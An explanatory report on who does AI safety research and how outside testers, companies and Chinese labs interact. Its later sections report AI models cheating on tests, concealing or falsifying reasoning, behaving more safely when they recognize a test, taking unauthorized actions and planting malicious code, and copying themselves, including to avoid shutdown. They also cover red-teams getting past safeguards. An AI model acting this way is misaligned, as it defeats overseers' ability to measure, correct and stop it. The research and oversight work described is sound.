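Both methods solved problems that their companies already wanted to solve. Strauss and colleagues tried to find out what happens to other problems. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Universities contributed to 795 of these and companies to 383. After dividing each paper among its authors' employers, they found that safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

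The companies therefore do not neglect safety in general, but they seldom publish on how models affect people after release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk and found them in only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
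| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and cheating for reward | 16 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |

In these figures, credit for each paper is split among its authors' employers. Universities published a little over twice as much as the companies overall, but more than six times as much on misinformation. The companies came close to matching them only on factual and coding errors, which are also the failures that paying customers complain about most. That fits the authors' view that commercial incentives shape what companies study. The authors also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention toward speculative dangers inside the model and away from the ordinary ways people use it.

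Much of the list of neglected topics lies outside frontier safety research. Copyright and medical advice are serious matters, but a company could ignore both and still be excellent at preventing misuse of its models for weapons. Persuasion and models that cheat to earn reward are the listed topics that do belong to frontier safety, and few papers covered either. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the category of safeguards that includes Anthropic's classifiers.

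The keyword search will have missed some papers, as Delaney and colleagues' search did. Universities also neglected most of these topics, though they have no product to protect. This is probably due in large part to a lack of data, since a professor cannot easily study how a chatbot affects its users without records of their conversations. The companies have those records but, as Strauss and colleagues point out, they also have good reasons to keep them private. Detailed logs might reveal bias or manipulation, and a published study of them could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

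Delaney and colleagues had already listed reasons for keeping safety results private, and there is some evidence that companies are publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that output fell across most of their sample between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention two possible explanations, which publication counts cannot separate: DeepMind was reportedly holding papers back for competitive reasons, and it had taken on developing Gemini, which would have left its researchers less time to write.

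A company can use an unpublished fix to improve its own model, but competitors cannot copy it and outsiders cannot test whether it works. Joint research might help, though Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers that companies and universities wrote jointly. Companies and universities exchange people much more readily than they publish together.

The dataset omits at least one large set of citations, the roughly 13,000 to OpenAI's main paper on InstructGPT. Including them would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to nearly 31,000. The omission makes the companies' influence look smaller than it was, though even without those citations they had one and a half times as many as the universities, from fewer than half as many papers.

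### The end of the promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On paper, this gave safety staff unusual power inside a company, because a product had to be delayed if the safety research was not ready.

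Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. It said its tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrived in the meantime. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some safeguards for future models, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for any company acting alone.

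The company also cited competition. According to PC Gamer, its new policy warns that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress on them. It also requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had replaced hard barriers with arguments that it judges reasonable itself, but credited it with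 saying so openly before it broke the promise.

Anthropic's point about its tests is a good one, because a rule that depends on a measurement is not much use when nobody can make the measurement. But uncertainty could equally have justified a stricter rule, under which a company stops unless it can show that the risk is low. Although Anthropic applied the existing safeguards in doubtful cases, it gave up the obligation to stop when the safeguards for the next level do not exist, which is when an obligation would matter most.

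### Staff doubts and the delays of 2026

Companies have paused work, usually after something went wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, Anthropic had paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorized actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

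*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), by Madison Mills, published by Axios on November 24, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many staff no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

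Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made human feedback so successful. It rewards a model for scoring well, and a more capable model gets better at scoring well by cheating. Mills' sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which weakens one of the main ways researchers check on them. Some staff feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

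OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company disputed the central claim that they have models they are struggling to make safe enough to release. Accounts from unnamed sources cannot show how widespread the doubts are, and worried people may be more likely to talk to a reporter, but these sources are among the few people who have used the models.

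One proposal under discussion is for companies to keep their most powerful models for internal use. That would prevent misuse by customers, but it would also cut off most outside researchers, who normally get to study a model because the company sells access to it.

Six days after Mills' report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. This delay is separate from the pause in releases over the classifiers. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more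 than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the delay if the staff stay in their new roles.

Anthropic's delay in training its latest model does not seem to have worried investors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day, less than two weeks after it was listed. Rumors of a codebreaking breakthrough were also circulating and may have contributed to the rise. Still, commercial pressure on safety decisions comes more from the fear of losing customers to a faster rival than from one day's share price.

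Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and adds that it is probably slightly too low. The group was more impressed by another of Amodei's announcements, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If Anthropic kept to that rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later. No one has published an estimate of how much the delay will improve security and alignment, which was its stated purpose.

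A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym, asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training runs, when the company moves its computers to post-training. Another reader answered that if Anthropic were faking a pause, somebody inside the company would probably say so.

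## Western universities, nonprofits and government institutes

Researchers outside the Western developers can get their findings into practice in several ways. They can publish a method for companies to copy, or test a model that is already public. Some test unreleased models under contract, write papers with a company's staff, or take grants that companies help to fund. Others go to work for a developer.

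### Methods that companies copy

Researchers can publish a method without a developer's permission, but only the developer decides whether to use it. At least one university method has spread widely this way. In May 2023 a Stanford team led by Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell released *Direct Preference Optimization*, which made learning from human feedback much simpler.

The Stanford team showed that a separate reward model was unnecessary. The standard procedure penalizes a model for drifting too far from its original behavior, and under that penalty any trained model already implies a set of rewards, namely those for which it would be the best possible result:

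reward = β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability) + constant

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant depends only on the question, so it cancels out when a developer compares two answers to the same question. The developer can therefore adjust the model directly until its implied rewards fit people's choices. Suppose training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. With β at 0.1, the rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53 percent chance that a person would pick the preferred answer. People did pick it, so training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

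The method needs much less computing power than the standard one, which is partly why a university could develop it. The team's largest model had about 6 billion parameters, and much of the human preference data came from datasets released by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta used the method for Llama 3, which came out eleven months after the paper. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the method required less computing than the usual alternative and gave better results, especially at following instructions. Meta also used it in safety training. Meta's account is unusually good evidence of uptake because it names the outside method and gives the reasons for choosing it. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering the method to customers who wanted to adapt its models.

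Developers that publish their training recipes now tend to combine the method with reinforcement learning, as Meta did for Llama 4 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether their main models depend on the method. Like human feedback itself, the method appealed to companies because it saved money and improved the product.

Companies have copied policy ideas too. The idea of safety frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced models can do without human help. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the concept in 2023, a company first tried it that September, and twelve developers have now published such policies. Anthropic, however, credits its own example for the spread of these frameworks.

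Each company wrote its own framework, though, and could weaken it later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks of five Western developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

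### Tests on public models

Researchers who test an open-weight model, or a closed one through paid access, choose the questions and publish the results without asking the company. But they test the model after its release, and a closed model normally has its safeguards switched on, which makes it hard to tell what it could do without them.

METR usually evaluates models in partnership with their developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in such partnerships. The other three, produced without company involvement, all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. American companies have given METR information that paying customers cannot get, such as a model's unedited reasoning and answers to questions about its training.

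METR tries to avoid depending on AI companies financially as well. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, so for now access limits it more than money does.

### Terms of testing before release

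Pre-deployment testing in the United States and Britain depends on voluntary agreements. The developer chooses the testers, sets the dates and decides which version of the model to provide. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compiled leading developers' testing terms, partly from their answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Testers named | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access before release | Publication of results |
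|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early version of the model | Not given | After company review, with possible cuts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine | Version without refusal training or filters | More than two weeks, at most three | Pre-release work needs approval; tests run on the released model do not |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Safety filters off | More than three weeks, at most five | Company staff write the reports |
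| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible cuts |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No external testing mentioned | Not given | Not given | Not given |

A version without refusal training matters because testers can't find out what a model knows if it declines every dangerous question, but an attacker who later gets past the refusals will be able to. OpenAI and xAI do well on this point, although the evidence for xAI's terms comes from its own survey answers and it did not name its testers.

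Outside testers work under tight time limits. The UK AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before release. A week is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design one for a new kind of misbehavior and have the company fix the problems it reveals. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended after the company's staff had begun using the model widely, too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

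Most of the companies do not keep records of what testers ask, or will stop keeping them on request. This protects the tests, since a developer that stored the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident.

Google DeepMind gives outside testers the least public voice. It pays them and lets them choose their methods, but its own experts rate the severity of their findings and write the reports. Google DeepMind doesn't name the testers, so readers can't ask them whether the reports summarize their findings fairly.

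The European Union's code of practice, which applies to American companies that sign it, calls for independent testers with adequate access. Its examples include access to a model's internal activations, which no company in the table reported giving. A signatory can go without outside testers if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts. Among the Chinese developers surveyed, only Z.ai described any terms. It reported unlimited queries and freedom to publish without approval after release. These stated terms are more generous than any Western company's.

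In a wider assessment the following month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described outside reviews as "far from independent". That is a fair description of the contracts, but METR's dealings with OpenAI show how much an outsider can still achieve on such terms.

### METR's advice on gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

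OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. OpenAI would consider only advice that concerned catastrophic risk and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Several requests concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten experts on the company's three other biology tests, so the result on ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as dangerous. METR asked for further checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. The earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI switched to a corrected one and reran all the models. It also used o3 to insert mistakes into laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss on the results.

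An appendix to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists which outside recommendations the company adopted and which it rejected. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one of the urgent recommendations only partly addressed.

That item was a recommendation to specify what result would put a model at "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. When METR discussed this recommendation in its public account, it originally mentioned differences between the published study and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, and METR did.

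Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High level. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. METR improved the evidence behind that decision within weeks, which few academic papers can do. But its role did not include judging the decision itself, and the deadline ruled out any advice that would have taken a month to follow.

### Confidentiality and company approval

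METR works under nondisclosure agreements with the companies it examines. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with access to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning. The model cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. If cheating counts as failure, the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figure is more than 270 hours. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

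Deeper access would not entirely solve this problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's informal understanding was that they were checking for trade secrets, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR's good experience so far is only partly reassuring, because the public would never see a report that a company had blocked.

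Testers also have to take some of developers' answers on trust. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed the model's abilities or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed they were true and said it had not verified them.

METR's published reviews can be critical despite confidentiality. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized a section of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument rested on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, but called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It expected the company to revise the public version. This is a modest influence, since a revision would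 improve the report without changing the model.

Outsiders have also begun to examine how companies monitor their own AI agents. In October 2026, a review by METR and Redwood Research staff found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI widened the monitoring's coverage.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has expertise in national security that few nonprofits can match. It says it attacks companies' safeguards to help governments understand the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

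Its work with OpenAI in 2025 went through all five steps from question to check. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The institute kept looking for ways around the safeguards, and OpenAI kept strengthening them in response, through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

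The institute described its findings in more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its classifiers. In the institute's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a working attack generally took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

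OpenAI published no before-and-after failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. There is still strong evidence that the institute's findings led to fixes, because OpenAI itself attributes specific changes to the institute. The American center reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Government testers also contributed to the Anthropic classifiers that block help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British and American teams attacked several early versions. One of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards rather than just block that attack.

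In April 2026, the institute's experts took six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might work perfectly well, but argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no company should make that decision alone.

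A company can also refuse testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards.

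Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Concern about another incident might explain the refusal, but Ticong found no stated reason. The institute later tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but the episode shows that years of cooperation do not give it a right to access new models.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the institute's shift from safety to security might also leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. Companies publish little on these harms, and the institute was one of the bodies best placed to study them before it narrowed its focus.

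### Grants, joint papers and hiring

The UK AI Security Institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 and awards grants of up to £1 million for work on making AI systems act as intended. The institute puts the first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. Grantees can also get computing power and, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports, guidance from the institute's scientists.

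The sum is large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $12 million on comparable technical projects in the previous year.

AI developers provide some of the Alignment Project's funding. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), or roughly a fifth of the total. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic among the other backers. Company money need not bias the research, particularly when a public body runs the fund. Paying for research doesn't oblige a developer to use the results, and the grants alone don't give anyone access to an unreleased model. Most of the funded projects are too recent to show whether developers will use their findings.

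Fellowships put outside researchers in contact with a company's staff. Anthropic's program, for example, pays researchers for several months and gives them mentors from the company. Anthropic selects the fellows, so it has considerable influence over which questions they study, and it can assess people it might hire early on.

Joint papers can give outside researchers deeper access, though Strauss and colleagues found few of them. One from 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert behavior, and Apollo Research built tests of whether the training worked. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which may explain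 some of the fall. Apollo Research could not have retrained o3 without OpenAI, and its outside testing made OpenAI's result more credible.

Hiring also brings knowledge into a company, without a paper or a research contract. Mitchell, who co-led the work on the Stanford method, joined OpenAI. The company gains someone who knows the method thoroughly and can argue for it in internal meetings, but the university loses a researcher who could criticize the company freely.

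People also move from AI companies to nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human feedback at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. Former insiders know what to ask a developer for, but their past employment can count against them in government. In April 2026, Transformer relayed a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the American testing center, then reversed its decision while Burns was going through the hiring process.

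## Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories

Chinese safety researchers mostly study models that are already public. They can retrain a downloaded model and inspect its weights and activations, but they can only send prompts to a closed one.

### The main research groups

At Tsinghua, the largest Chinese producer in ETO's count, Jun Zhu, Hang Su and Yinpeng Dong work on making large models robust and trustworthy, according to a doctoral student's home page. Zhang Bo, who helped set up Tsinghua's AI group in 1978, said in a 2022 speech that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was rudimentary. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, points out that Zhang has some incentive to emphasize the danger because he is also chief scientist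 of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems.

Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua have developed a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Earlier methods tend to suppress such knowledge, and someone with the model's parameters may be able to restore it with more training. The new method erases it from the model's internal activations, and the researchers say retraining cannot recover it. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the method did better than the alternatives in tests on science questions and hazardous knowledge. If it also holds up against determined attackers, it would be particularly useful to Chinese developers, who release many open-weight models.

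Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked with colleagues at Peking, Zhejiang, Stanford and Princeton to study protein models, AI systems that biologists use to predict or design proteins. They built their tests from 429 known toxins and viral proteins, and their attacks got past the safety filters up to 70 percent of the time. Making a known toxin would still take much more work than recovering its sequence on a computer.

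Zeng Yi's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences works under several names. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks, and Zeng, the last of its 21 authors, lists five affiliations. One is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. The Academy's Institute of Automation leads it with help from Peking and Beijing Normal universities, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Anyone who counts institutions instead of people could easily overestimate the number of separate teams.

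Yang Min's group at Fudan University in Shanghai specializes in testing whether AI agents will act dangerously. One of its newer projects, AutoControl Arena, builds simulated workplaces automatically. Ordinary code runs the files and databases, which have to stay consistent, and a language model writes the dialogue. In these simulations, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

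### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the 45-degree principle

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, the InternLM series, so its researchers can test a safety fix in training instead of recommending it to another developer. Logogram calls the lab one of the most active safety research organizations in China and credits it with much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

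State backing alone doesn't lead a laboratory to emphasize safety research. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Huang has also called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it. But the academy has not been a major producer of safety research, and Logogram sees no sign that it divides its resources the way Huang recommends.

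The Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, introduced the "45-degree" principle in a speech at the city's World AI Conference in 2024. Under this principle, developers should match every gain in capability with an equal gain in safety, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

This slogan is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit. Suppose a new model's score on a capability test rises from 40 to 60, while the share of dangerous requests it refuses rises from 80 to 90 percent. Whether the developer has kept to the line depends on how one scales the two numbers. Concordia AI plots 47 models by capability and safety, and the open-weight ones, most of them Chinese, tend to fall below the line. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found the chart informative but admitted not having traced the scores back to what the models do.

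The host also thought the principle implies there is little point in developing safeguards far ahead of the capabilities they are for. Waiting would be a mistake if the safeguards take longer to develop than the capabilities. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when its misuse classifiers were not good enough for its newest models.

A paper on the principle sorts safety methods into three layers. Methods in the lowest layer train a model to behave roughly as intended, those in the middle let people inspect and correct it, and those at the top have it reflect on its own values and the consequences of its actions. Logogram found some of the sorting questionable. For example, the paper puts learning from human feedback in the middle layer and unlearning in the lowest, though both often involve similar retraining. It also lists mechanistic interpretability as a method, though it is closer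 to a goal researchers have not yet reached.

Zhou wants developers to build safety in from the beginning, and the laboratory's main attempt at this is SafeWork-R1, a model from July 2025. The laboratory first trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with answers a program could check. Logogram saw no obvious difference between this method and the way companies already train their best models. The model may still be safer than others, but the training method does not seem to be the new approach Zhou described.

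AgentDoG, another of the laboratory's projects, is easier for a company to adopt. It is a set of three small models that monitor an AI agent, flag unsafe behavior and identify the source of the risk and the harm that could follow. Its makers argue that it diagnoses such failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They released the models openly, along with 500 human-checked agent interactions, so a developer can test AgentDoG on its own agents before deciding whether to use it.

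### Fudan's self-replication experiments

An AI system that can copy itself is harder to shut down, so several companies treat self-replication as one of the most serious risks. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models for this ability and reported the lowest level of risk. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two less capable models could already copy themselves.

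The Fudan team tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. It needed open-weight models because a "copy" of a closed model would still depend on its developer's servers. The team connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same machine, and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded only if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

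Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. The task sometimes took more than 30 steps, and the systems had to solve problems such as missing software. In one failed trial, a system identified another program as a possible obstacle and shut down the program running its own model.

The paper's title overstates the result. The researchers gave the order to replicate, and the model's files were already on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. A system escaping human control would also have to steal or pay for another computer. In a further test, a system copied itself to avoid a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code telling it to. With only ten trials per model, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

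The study is more convincing about refusals. Neither model refused in any trial, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to do so. Pan and colleagues recommended that developers start this training, which would take fairly little effort to try.

A larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), tested 32 open-weight models from nine developers, again with ten trials each. Eleven replicated themselves at least once. The smallest had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 percent at that size to 70 percent at 123 billion parameters. The team also described cases in which a system learned during an unrelated task that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. These cases show that such behavior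 is possible, but not how common it would be.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory later put 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed some tendency toward uncontrolled replication, according to AI Safety in China.

### Models that behave better in tests

The Fudan group found another problem while running a standard safety test on QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model. The model sometimes recognized in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and then behaved more safely. In *Evaluation Faking* (2025, revised 2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how common this was. They do not claim that models intend to deceive. A model may simply have learned from human writing that people behave better when watched.

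In the 2025 version, the team gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, each inside a role-play story designed to get past refusals. Some models got no hint of a test, and others got a full description of it, including how the researchers would score the answers. Another model read the reasoning behind each answer and recorded whether it mentioned a test. Its judgments matched those of human readers in 95 percent of a sample of 400.

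| Model | Safe answers, no hint | Safe answers, told of the test | Mentioned a test, no hint | Mentioned a test, told of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 40% | 12% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 3% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 6% | 80% |

The smallest models hardly changed, but some of the larger ones changed a lot. A memory of recent tests had a similar effect even when nobody told the models they were being tested. On average, it made them 2.3 times as likely to recognize a test and raised their safety scores by 19 percent. A memory of ordinary conversations had a much smaller effect.

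Recognition may not explain all of this. In one variation, the researchers kept the memory of recent tests but told the models that no test was under way. Mistral Large mentioned a test in only 6 percent of cases, yet 72 percent of its answers were safe. When its memory held ordinary conversations instead, and it was told the same thing, only 6 percent were safe. The model may have recognized the test without mentioning it, or a memory full of harmful requests may have made it cautious. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, mentioned a test in 92 percent of cases when it had a memory of recent tests, but only 7 percent of its answers were safe.

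Fan and colleagues also found that, on average, reasoning models recognized tests in 16 percent more cases than other models did. But DeepSeek-V3 reacted more strongly than R1, the reasoning model built on it.

Without a hint, no model mentioned a test in more than 12 percent of cases, so most of the effect in 2025 depended on the researchers' hints. The International AI Safety Report later warned that models increasingly recognize tests, so the problem is probably worse now. It affects every outside tester, including METR and the British institute.

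### The Shanghai risk framework

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It can apply to any developer's models, whereas Western developers write safety frameworks for their own. Users assess a risk by considering where a model operates, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

They then place the model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A model that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has dealt with the risk.

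The laboratory tried this out in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a companion report on 18 models available by July 10, 2025. Thirteen were open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and the French company Mistral, and five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
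| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The biological result was uncertain because the laboratory had not worked out in enough detail how a model could contribute to an actual attack. Some models were better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but no model completed an attack from beginning to end in the cyber tests. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized both findings in his newsletter, Import AI, and concluded that Chinese and Western researchers were worrying about the same risks and getting similar results.

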